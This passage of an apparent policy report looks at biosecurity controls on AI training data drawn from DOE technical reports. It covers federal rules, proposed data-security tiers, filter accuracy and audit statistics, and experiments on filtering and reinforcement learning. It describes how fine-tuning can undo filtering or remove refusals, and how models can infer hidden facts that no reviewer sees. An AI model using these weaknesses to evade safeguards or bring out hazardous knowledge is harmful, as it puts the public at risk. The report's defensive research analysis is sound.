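One can reasonably argue for regulating laboratory work but not computational work. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and the Congressional Research Service points out that such designs may not work when someone makes and tests them. Officials can also inspect an order for synthetic DNA much more easily than a model's weights. On November 5, 2026, the White House also issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence ordered.

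However, a person planning to cause harm will not send a proposal to a funding agency. They could look for an uncertified supplier, since the purchasing rule applies only to people and institutions with federal funding. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers asked Congress to make screening mandatory for this kind of material and the equipment that makes it. Controls on physical materials also do not restrict the knowledge and planning that come before an order, where a language model would be most likely to help.

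### The four objects under the two policies

| Object | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The single report | A plan could limit what authors said about a reviewed project; a finished report needed no new review | Much the same, with a general instruction to avoid harmful releases |
| The collection | No review | No review |
| The question set | No mention | No mention, but probably purely computational work |
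| The weights | Voluntary oversight if the model could directly enable certain designs | No prohibition unless the work involves an entity of concern |

The question set is the hardest of these to classify. The 2026 policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research, so writing questions from biology reports might qualify. If so, a national laboratory with federal life-science funding would have to evaluate the project, including whether it is research "with a biological agent." A list of questions involves no such agent, so the laboratory could truthfully say no, even if the set included answers that a risk-mitigation plan would have kept out of a journal.

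OSTP could close this gap with a concept already in the policy. The policy's definition of serious consequences says that they "could include an information hazard," which usually means harm from spreading true information. Officials would only have to ask about that harm when a project produces a dataset or a model.

### Biosecurity levels for data

Several groups have proposed controls on biological data itself. The most detailed proposal, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. These levels do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

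| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs of who used the data |
| BDL-2 | Properties of concern in viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
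| BDL-3 | Properties of concern in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Enhanced properties in variants from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment." They would bring their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already analyze patient records this way, though seldom to train large AI models. For models trained on the most hazardous data, the environment should also block export of the weights, so nobody could publish them.

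Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless argue that their proposal would help open-weight developers. If the dangerous data is controlled, someone who downloads a model cannot easily train it on the data the developer left out, so publishing the model is less worrying. They support the general idea with experiments in which developers left viral data out of the training of biological models, which then did worse on tasks involving viruses.

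Unlike the federal policies, the tiers are based on what a model could learn from the data, which is also what someone screening training data needs to know. But they are of limited use for OSTI's reports. The proposal covers only newly created data, because controls do little once data has been widely copied, and the investigator would classify the data before collecting it. Old public reports would therefore remain outside the controls, as they do under the 2026 policy. The tiers also deal mainly with measurements and genetic sequences, so they may not suit a prose report that contains a conclusion without the data behind it.

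Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs data closely related to a skill to learn that skill. They acknowledge that models might instead learn it by generalizing from large amounts of less sensitive data, in which case the levels would need revision. Some models can already do part of this.

They also criticize earlier DURC rules for asking scientists to decide what is "reasonably anticipated," a standard they consider too vague, though their own levels use the same phrase. To make the levels more objective, they want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would specify the virus families, types of data and quantities at each level. The board's rules would apply to private companies as well as federal grantees, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them.

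The proposal would keep most biological data open, with the "vast majority" in BDL-0, but it doesn't give a precise share. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a page for a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that 1% would be restricted. That estimate is rough and covers biological data, so it is a poor guide to what share of DOE's technical reports would raise concerns.

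The proposal's support is also easy to overstate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, these researchers endorsed using data controls to prevent harmful applications of AI, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They did not necessarily agree to these five levels. *Science* published a shorter version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

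### Managed access

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would control access to the tools instead of the data. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes stricter access for riskier tools, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify that users meet them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two proposals as complementary, and both could be used together for a model that stays on its developer's servers. For an open-weight model such as Genesis-Science-1, managed access could work only before release.

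In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) proposes managed access for a different reason. He argues that US biological data is scattered across incompatible systems, which holds back both science and security, and he wants a common framework with a single data-use agreement. This could make data easier for approved researchers to use while recording who has it. DOE could use something similar for the parts of its collection it decides not to publish.

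### The case for openness

The most concrete objection to data controls is that they might have slowed the response to COVID-19. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020, and that vaccine developers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research that followed might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The post's author admires the proposal and sees this as a problem of implementation. An automatic exception would reduce the delay, but it would also open the data when misuse could be especially harmful.

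Delay can be a problem in ordinary times too. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. These problems would burden researchers who follow the rules. The proposal also acknowledges that it can work in the long run only if all countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

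Withholding data can also make models worse at useful work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes that the most competitive AI systems use all the data available and that the main way to remove a hazardous ability is to exclude "large swaths of data from training." *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of the relevant chapter, emphasizes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas and that new ones are an early sign of what AI will soon be able to do. This is a reason to watch for a few important new datasets rather than restrict biology broadly. Watching would also take fewer resources, but someone would still have to decide how to handle a worrying dataset when one appeared.

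The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, goes further in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*. It argues that the United States has failed to produce enough high-quality, usable data, while China collects public data from around the world. This adds weight to the objection, familiar from export controls, that restricting public reports would mostly burden American developers.

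Congress has shown at least as much interest in making biological data easier to use as in restricting it. One bill that the Congressional Research Service describes would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards for making certain biological datasets ready for AI models. Another would promote AI research while guarding against its use to develop chemical or biological threats.

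## Filtering a large collection and estimating what gets through

Checking a million reports for dangerous material by hand, at 15 minutes each, would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. In practice, software has to scan every report and select a small share for people to read.

Two measures describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of sensitive reports that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Improving one usually worsens the other. A filter that flagged every report would have perfect recall, but it would not separate the sensitive reports from the rest.

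### Keyword lists, classifiers and language models

The filter that needs the least computation is a list of terms. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used one in *Deep Ignorance* to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 relevant papers and kept 6,178 after checking. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The rest, about 92% of 410 million web documents, passed without further review.

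In tests, the list had a recall of 98%, but its precision was only 58% on one set of documents and 44% on another. False alarms are easy to find by reading the flagged documents, but misses are much harder to find because nobody reads the rest. In OSTI's collection, misses might include a 1958 typescript in which scanning software misread the important word, or a report that uses a name scientists no longer use.

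A classifier learns from labeled examples and scores a whole passage, so it can take context into account. O'Brien and colleagues trained one on about 198,000 documents and used it to recheck what the list had flagged. In the last stage of pretraining, which contained more science, this reduced the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5%. The two filters together still made some odd mistakes, such as removing an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19.

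A classifier also learns the mistakes of whoever labeled its examples. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) analyzed nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their algorithms found 90% of the classified cables with under 11% false positives, but the researchers concluded that officials had long had trouble identifying sensitive information consistently. If a developer trains and tests a classifier on such inconsistent decisions, a high score may only mean that the classifier has copied the inconsistency.

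A large language model can instead work from written rules. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of rules did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A much smaller model trained on labeled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the full training set would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the small model.

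Chen and colleagues also filtered text with the small model and Sonnet in sequence. A model trained on the text that passed this double filter did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspected this happened because their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real ones. A developer should therefore test a filter on real reports from the collection it will screen.

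The cost of using a large model matters less for DOE because even a million reports is a tiny collection compared with the web. A developer could probably afford to have a strong model read every one. It is less clear how much better the results would be. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT did no better than older classifiers at finding government documents exempt from disclosure because they recorded internal deliberations. Current models are much stronger, but a developer would still need to tell them what to look for.

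Knowledge of what counts as a nuclear secret is in restricted classification guides. When Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear content with NNSA, DOE's weapons agency, NNSA could not share certain classified information. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA then checked the scores against the correct labels. DOE could help a developer test a report filter in the same way, preferably with some real reports among the artificial ones.

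### People checking the software

The State Department has already used a trained classifier to screen government documents on a large scale. It has to review classified diplomatic cables for release when they reach 25 years old, but there are too many for its staff to read, so it trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions. The model marks a cable for release or for continued secrecy only when its confidence is high. People decide the remaining cables and check random samples of the ones the model marked.

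Government Executive (2023) reported that in a State Department pilot on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96% of the time. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reported that by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people needed to read by 80%. The department also relies on its staff to notice when the topics in the cables change, because a model trained on cables from 1995 and 1996 could misjudge cables about a crisis that began in 1998. This problem would be much greater for OSTI's collection, which covers more than 75 years.

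High agreement can be misleading when sensitive documents are rare. Slides posted by the National Academies show that the department, considering only its own interests, declassified about 98% of the 1998 cables. A program that approved every cable would have agreed with 98% of those decisions while identifying none of the sensitive cables.

In a more useful check described in the same slides, human reviewers reread 2,037 cables that the model had declassified and agreed with 99.5% of its decisions, or all but about ten. At that rate, every 100,000 cables the model released would include about 500 that a reviewer might have handled differently. An earlier check found less agreement than expected, which the department traced to a misinterpretation of its declassification guidance.

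### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a million reports, of which 0.1% are sensitive. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not sensitive | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flags are correct, a precision of about 4.5%. The filter is unlikely to flag any given harmless report, but harmless reports outnumber sensitive ones 999 to 1. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the flags would take about 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Because reviewers would find nothing wrong with 21 of every 22 flagged reports, they could easily start approving them without reading carefully.

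The developer could recheck the flagged reports with another filter. If it kept 90% of the sensitive ones and only 10% of the false alarms, people would have 2,853 reports to read, which would take about 710 hours. But the two filters together would miss 145 sensitive reports, up from 50 with the first alone.

The result also depends heavily on how common sensitive reports are. Nobody knows this rate for OSTI, and the yield of DOE's page searches at the National Archives varied more than a thousandfold. If 0.01% of the reports were sensitive instead of 0.1%, the same filter would raise about as many false alarms, but only about one flag in 210 would be correct.

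Alternatively, the developer could skip the human review and leave out everything the filter flagged, which would remove about 2% of the collection. An archive would be wrong to close 20,000 harmless reports to readers, but the public could still read them if a developer only left them out of a training set. However, the false alarms would come mostly from fields close to the sensitive ones, such as reactor safety or infectious disease, and the model could lose a large part of what it would have learned about those fields.

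### What a random audit can show

To learn about the 50 reports that the filter missed, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged reports, because reading the flagged ones doesn't reveal what the filter missed. Lawyers do this when software sorts documents for a lawsuit, and they call it an elusion test. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* explains that when relevant documents are very rare, people have to read a great many randomly chosen documents to estimate recall directly, which is one reason elusion tests have become popular.

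Suppose auditors read 3,000 unflagged reports and find nothing sensitive. If the true share of sensitive reports is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random reports is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 3,000 reports, *p* is 0.1%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the unflagged reports are sensitive, which could still be roughly 1,000 reports.

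That is as many as the whole collection contained before filtering. A developer that never ran the filter would pass the same audit about one time in twenty. In the example, where 50 sensitive reports remain, the auditors have only a 14% chance of finding one. To show with the same confidence that no more than 50 remain, they would have to read about 59,000 reports and find no sensitive ones. This would take nearly 15,000 hours, almost three times as long as reviewing all the flags.

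Auditors can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the reports most likely to be sensitive, such as old reports with no record of a release review and those that scored just below the filter's cutoff. They should also audit each stage that removes documents from further review. The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a guide for legal reviews, treats checking an exclusion step as separate from checking the whole review. For the filter in *Deep Ignorance*, this would mean sampling from the 92% of documents that the keyword list cleared.

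An audit also depends on whether the auditors can recognize a sensitive report. If they can't consult the classification guides, finding nothing in 3,000 reports may show only that they did not know what to look for.

### Experiments on filtered training data

Removing documents is only useful if it changes what the model can do. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and another on text that had passed the keyword list. For a third, they also used the classifier to help filter the text in the last stage of pretraining.

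The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice biology questions, used as a fairly harmless substitute for questions about biological weapons. Many were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore separated out 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone.

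| Questions | Unfiltered | Keyword list only | List and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

On the 868 harder questions, the filtered models beat random guessing by about half as much as the unfiltered model did. On a version of the test that did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips and added less than 1% to the training computation.

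Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, again with chance at 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because it removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The cutoff they chose caused no significant loss on any test of ordinary abilities. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Even the unfiltered model scored not far above chance on the weapons questions, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise score well on them.

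Both groups removed whole documents, although a long and useful report may contain only one paragraph of concern. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They either hid unwanted tokens from the model or left them in the text without training the model to predict them. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighboring subject to keep, because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

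Hiding medical tokens made the largest model roughly 7,000 times less efficient at learning about medicine, meaning that training on unfiltered text could have produced a model equally good at predicting medical writing with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents made learning about 30 times less efficient. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering tokens slightly reduced their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

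The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical text, which the filter directly interferes with, and does not mean that the model is 7,000 times safer. The exam results are better evidence of lost ability. Rathi and Radford also found that when a classifier is fairly accurate, a small increase in its errors makes filtering much less effective. Developers can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but the model then loses some ability in every subject.

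### Where filtering weakens

O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 biology questions along with passages that contained the answers. The filtered models did well because they could still use the passages, even though they lacked the knowledge themselves. This is a serious limitation of filtering for a scientific model, since laboratories will want to connect the model to reports, databases and search tools. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is true when a single passage contains the answer, but it is less reassuring when the answer depends on several reports that the person would not have thought to combine.

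Someone with the weights can also train the model further. Filtering withstands this far better than safeguards that developers add after pretraining, but the protection is still limited. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Training the models on those proteins afterward restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while pretraining a billion-parameter model. Restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone.

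O'Brien and colleagues expect the difficulty of assembling good data to be a major obstacle for someone trying to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. The obstacle would be much smaller if the knowledge came from reports that DOE had left out of a training set but kept on OSTI.GOV.

It is unclear how well filtering works in much larger models. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question, along with the ability of models to infer knowledge from information scattered through their training data. Genesis-Science-1 is supposed to have around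 a trillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the largest model in any of these experiments.

Companies with large models could help answer this, but they publish little. OpenAI has said it filtered the training data for an open-weight model, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

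### Collections that are technical throughout

Most of these results come from web text, where dangerous science is rare and looks different from the text around it. A keyword list can clear a recipe or a football report immediately. In OSTI's collection, a sensitive report would sit among harmless ones that use much the same vocabulary. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keywords cannot separate hazardous from harmless knowledge in fields like those OSTI covers, because the two share concepts and patterns of cause and effect as well as words.

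In the *Deep Ignorance* tests, the keyword list flagged about 8% of web documents. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in a test set made up largely of biology papers and rewritten versions of them. If a filter flagged half of the harmless reports in a million-report collection, people would need about 125,000 hours to review them. A classifier would do better, but the 2% false-alarm rate in the worked example may not be realistic for every field.

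Filtering could also reduce a model's knowledge of ordinary science more than it did in the experiments. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents they removed in the last stage of pretraining with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the amount of science about the same. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of text so that the filtered and unfiltered sets would be the same size. DOE has no spare collection of old groundwater surveys to replace those a filter removes. If a filter removes half the reports on some specialized subject, the model will probably know less about it.

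The protein experiment is more encouraging because it suggests that filtering can be selective even when all the data is specialized. As Maiwald and colleagues scaled their models up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones gained only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. However, a public database had already labeled which proteins came from viruses, and there is no equivalent for sensitive paragraphs in technical reports. The effect was also uneven, with a single family of viruses accounting for more than three quarters of the loss on one test, so an average score could hide subjects on which filtering had almost no effect.

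*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before each one, so that the model can learn the subject and still refuse dangerous questions. This would avoid much of the damage to the model's knowledge of neighboring science, but the model would still learn the hazardous material, a criticism Chen and colleagues make of earlier methods that used markers. The problem matters most for open-weight models, since users can train them to stop refusing.

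*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available, but notes that researchers have not established which training content produces which abilities. DOE therefore has reason to run a small experiment before filtering the whole collection. It could train two small models, one on filtered reports and one on unfiltered, and compare them on both sensitive and ordinary questions in the same field.

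### Pairs of reports

All of these filters judge one document at a time, or part of one, so they cannot test for association. In the earlier example with facts A and B, a filter could correctly score both reports as harmless. Lowering its cutoff would not help, since neither report is unusual by itself.

The 100,000 reports considered earlier formed about 5 billion pairs, and a million reports form about 500 billion. Even if software could compare every pair and raised a false alarm only once in a million comparisons, it would produce 500,000 false alarms. Sorting the reports into a thousand equal-sized subjects and comparing only those within each subject would leave about 500 million pairs. But this would skip the other 99.9%, including any pair in which A came from chemistry and B from geology.

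Synthetic questions are easier to check in this respect because the relevant facts are already together in each question. With half a million questions and a false-alarm rate of 2%, people would have to review about 10,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, or less if the questions were short.

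## What training on questions made from reports does to a model

After a reviewer removes the worrying questions from a question set, someone still has to find out what training on the rest does to the model. Reading the answer key isn't enough, because evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that RL on questions about one set of facts can also improve a model's answers about others.

### From a document to a rewarded answer

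In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned about a million web pages, Wikipedia articles, mathematical texts and code files into 1.2 million questions. A language model first discarded documents that had little content or made no sense on their own. Another sorted the rest by subject and gave each document up to three imagined readers, such as a doctor, a patient and a health journalist, so that the questions would reflect different interests. A model then used each document to write questions with short answers, such as a number, a date or a name. Each question had to include the necessary background, because the model in training would not see the document. A final check removed questions that gave away their own answers and those whose answers the document did not support.

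Given the invented paint report, such a system might ask how much thickness the paint loses each year in sea air, with "0.03 millimeters" as the answer. The question would have to name the paint and describe the conditions, which a reader of the report would already know.

The training program then uses the answer key to score the model's attempts. Cen and most of the other researchers discussed here used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the model's attempts at the same question with one another. In the simplest version, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

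advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the footbridge question and two of them reach the right answer, five years. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question.

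Because the reward depends on the final answer, an attempt that reaches "five years" through bad reasoning earns the same reward as one that divides correctly. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 28 disciplines, mentions a medical model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to combine facts soundly.

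### Results from four studies

Three other groups trained models on questions from more specialized sources. Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026), in *WildSci*, had a model write three questions from each paper in a sample from *Nature Communications* and kept 56,000 multiple-choice questions after filtering. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, started from a short task description, retrieved related passages from a library such as Wikipedia and trained on only 500 questions. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, built 640,730 problems from databases of experimental results to train a model called ether0. Its tasks included predicting a molecule's smell and altering a molecule to make it dissolve more easily.

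The table gives one main comparison from each study. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Study | Source material | Model size | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Web pages, Wikipedia, mathematics and code | 3 billion parameters | The same model after more pretraining on the source text | Average of 52.1 on seven tests, against 48.3 |
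| Liu and colleagues | Journal papers | 1.5 billion and 3 billion | The same models before RL | Average on three science tests rose from 24.5 to 31.8 and from 31.8 to 36.3 |
| Guo and colleagues | A task description and retrieved passages | 7 billion | The same model before RL | GPQA score rose from 23.2 to 36.3 |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Experimental chemistry databases | 24 billion | A specialized program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions | 70% of reactions predicted correctly after 46,000 examples, against 64.1% |

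The comparison by Cen and colleagues is the most useful for DOE because it separates the effect of the questions from the effect of the documents. The original model averaged 47.6. More pretraining on the documents added less than a point, while RL on 150,000 of the questions added 4.5. On one test of knowledge and reasoning, RL matched the pretrained model with about a hundredth of the source text. That figure excludes the computing time used to generate attempts and the contribution of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, which read the documents and chose the questions. The gains were uneven, with 10 points on a mathematics test and less than one point on each programming test.

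Liu and colleagues did not compare their models with models trained on the papers themselves, so their results don't measure how much the question format added. They did test whether the models had only learned how to answer in multiple-choice form. Within 20 training steps, about 95% of the answers were in a usable form, but accuracy kept rising long after that. The model improved most steadily in chemistry, physics and engineering, which had the most training questions. Training on mathematics problems alone slightly lowered its science scores. If this pattern holds for larger models, questions made from reports on a sensitive subject would improve a model most in that subject, and leaving them out would reduce that improvement to some extent.

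Guo and colleagues' result is harder to explain as learning from the source material, because five hundred questions cannot contain much graduate science. The model must already have had most of the knowledge it used. The starting model also mattered. A smaller Llama model that had not yet had instruction training did not improve at all, even when trained on questions written by people. The researchers attribute this to its lack of habits such as checking its own work and backing out of mistakes.

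ether0 beat the general-purpose models of early 2025 on every type of problem that required it to write its own answer. It also beat four human contractors, who could not use the internet or chemical databases. But the intensive training removed the model's ability to hold a conversation, and Narayanan and colleagues expect it to do poorly on chemistry unlike its training problems.

None of these four studies used government technical reports, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a test that did. Journal papers are probably the nearest substitute, but Liu and colleagues left out all figures and tables and told the question-writing model to avoid questions that depended on precise numbers. Engineering reports often put their most useful findings in tables. Questions made from them in the same way would leave out much of the useful information, and perhaps some information that could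 be sensitive.

The models were also small and still weak after training. The 3-billion-parameter model from Liu and colleagues scored 33% on GPQA questions, and the one from Cen and colleagues scored 23%, slightly worse than guessing. These results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a trillion-parameter model. Genesis-Science-1, for which DOE has invited RL tasks, could provide better evidence if DOE or Arcee publishes its scores from before and after RL training.

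### Whether RL adds knowledge or makes it easier to use

If RL mainly adds the knowledge in its questions, a reviewer can control what the model gains by screening the questions. But if RL mainly makes stored knowledge easier to use, even harmless questions could help bring out sensitive knowledge from pretraining.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found strong evidence that RL improves access. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, without letting them reason before answering. RL improved accuracy by about 27% in relative terms, even though none of the test questions concerned a fact from the training questions. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a Llama model went from 30% to 46%, and a model with 72 billion parameters gained a similar 15 points.

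To find out where the new correct answers came from, the researchers had the models answer each question up to 256 times. The trained models often did as well in one or two tries as the original models did in 16 or 32. The original models could usually produce the same facts within 256 tries, so those facts were already in their weights. RL made no meaningful difference on a set of very obscure questions, which the original models answered correctly about 4% to 5% of the time.

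A correct answer can affect training even if the model rarely gives it at first. If a model gives it once in 200 tries, a group of eight attempts will include it about 4% of the time, and training rewards it each time, making it more likely to appear again. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on questions whose correct answers had not come up in 128 tries. Training on these questions alone, about 18% of the data, produced about 83% of the improvement from training on all of it.

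Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, separated new facts from stored ones more strictly. They trained a model on questions about facts that seemed absent from pretraining text, then tested it on different types of facts that were common in pretraining text but that it had failed to recall. RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these from 0% to 10.1%. Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the correct answers, reached only 0.96% with the same questions.

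The ten percent gain is modest, but it exposes a limit of screening question sets. The questions contained none of the facts that the model became able to recall, so a reviewer could read and approve every question and answer without learning which parts of the pretraining text had become easier to recall. Filtering the pretraining text addresses this problem more directly, because RL cannot improve a model's access to a fact that it never stored and cannot work out.

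A skilled user can get some of the same benefit without RL. In a test on medical codes, a DeepSeek model trained to reason beat its ordinary counterpart by about 24 points. When Zhang and colleagues told both models to work down the hierarchy of codes before answering, the gap shrank to 7.5 points. RL may therefore help a novice more than an expert who knows how to ask. Asking the same question many times is less effective. When Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers from the original models, accuracy improved only slightly.

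There is also evidence that RL can extend what a model can do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL early in pretraining can expand a model's distribution, which is roughly the range of answers it has a realistic chance of giving. The developers of ProRL, a 2025 method for longer RL runs on several kinds of reasoning problem, also concluded that prolonged training extends what a model can solve. The ether0 results also suggest this. DeepSeek-R1, the model that supplied ether0's first examples of reasoning, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. Accuracy after training on those examples was often very low, then rose substantially during RL. The experiment with rare answers shows that a model with a low score may still have some ability, but better recall probably doesn't explain all of that improvement.

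These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A short factual question tests whether the model stored a fact and can retrieve it. Designing a molecule is a skill, which a model can build through repeated attempts and feedback. Questions made from technical reports could involve both. In the footbridge example, the rate of paint loss is a fact, while knowing to divide the thickness by it is a skill. The evidence favors the view that RL helps a model retrieve facts it already stores, but it is still unsettled how much RL creates new skills and how much it strengthens existing ones.

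RL can make a fact easier to use even if the fact was already in the weights, so the access result is not reassuring. If RL moves the right answer into the first reply, someone who could not have picked it out of 32 different replies can now use it.

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concluded that its open-weight model, even when adapted for misuse, was still less capable in biology and cybersecurity than a closed model the company already offered.

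### Facts that no training document states

Developers who remove a sensitive fact from the training text may leave hints to it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could put such hints together. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with made-up names. They used "City 50337", for example, for Paris without revealing this in the training text, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from it. When the researchers asked for the real names of such places, the trained models gave the correct city 56% of the time on average. The models could also answer questions about the country and its typical food, which none of the training statements mentioned.

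The other experiments had the same structure. Models trained on single input-output pairs from a hidden arithmetic rule, such as adding 14, could often write down the rule. Models trained only on individual coin flips learned something about how biased each coin was. In one comparison, telling two coins apart with 90% confidence required at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many examples.

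GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer than it did after training. This suggests that the model worked out the hidden fact during training rather than piecing it together from remembered examples when asked. A reviewer reading the model's written reasoning would therefore not have seen the inference.

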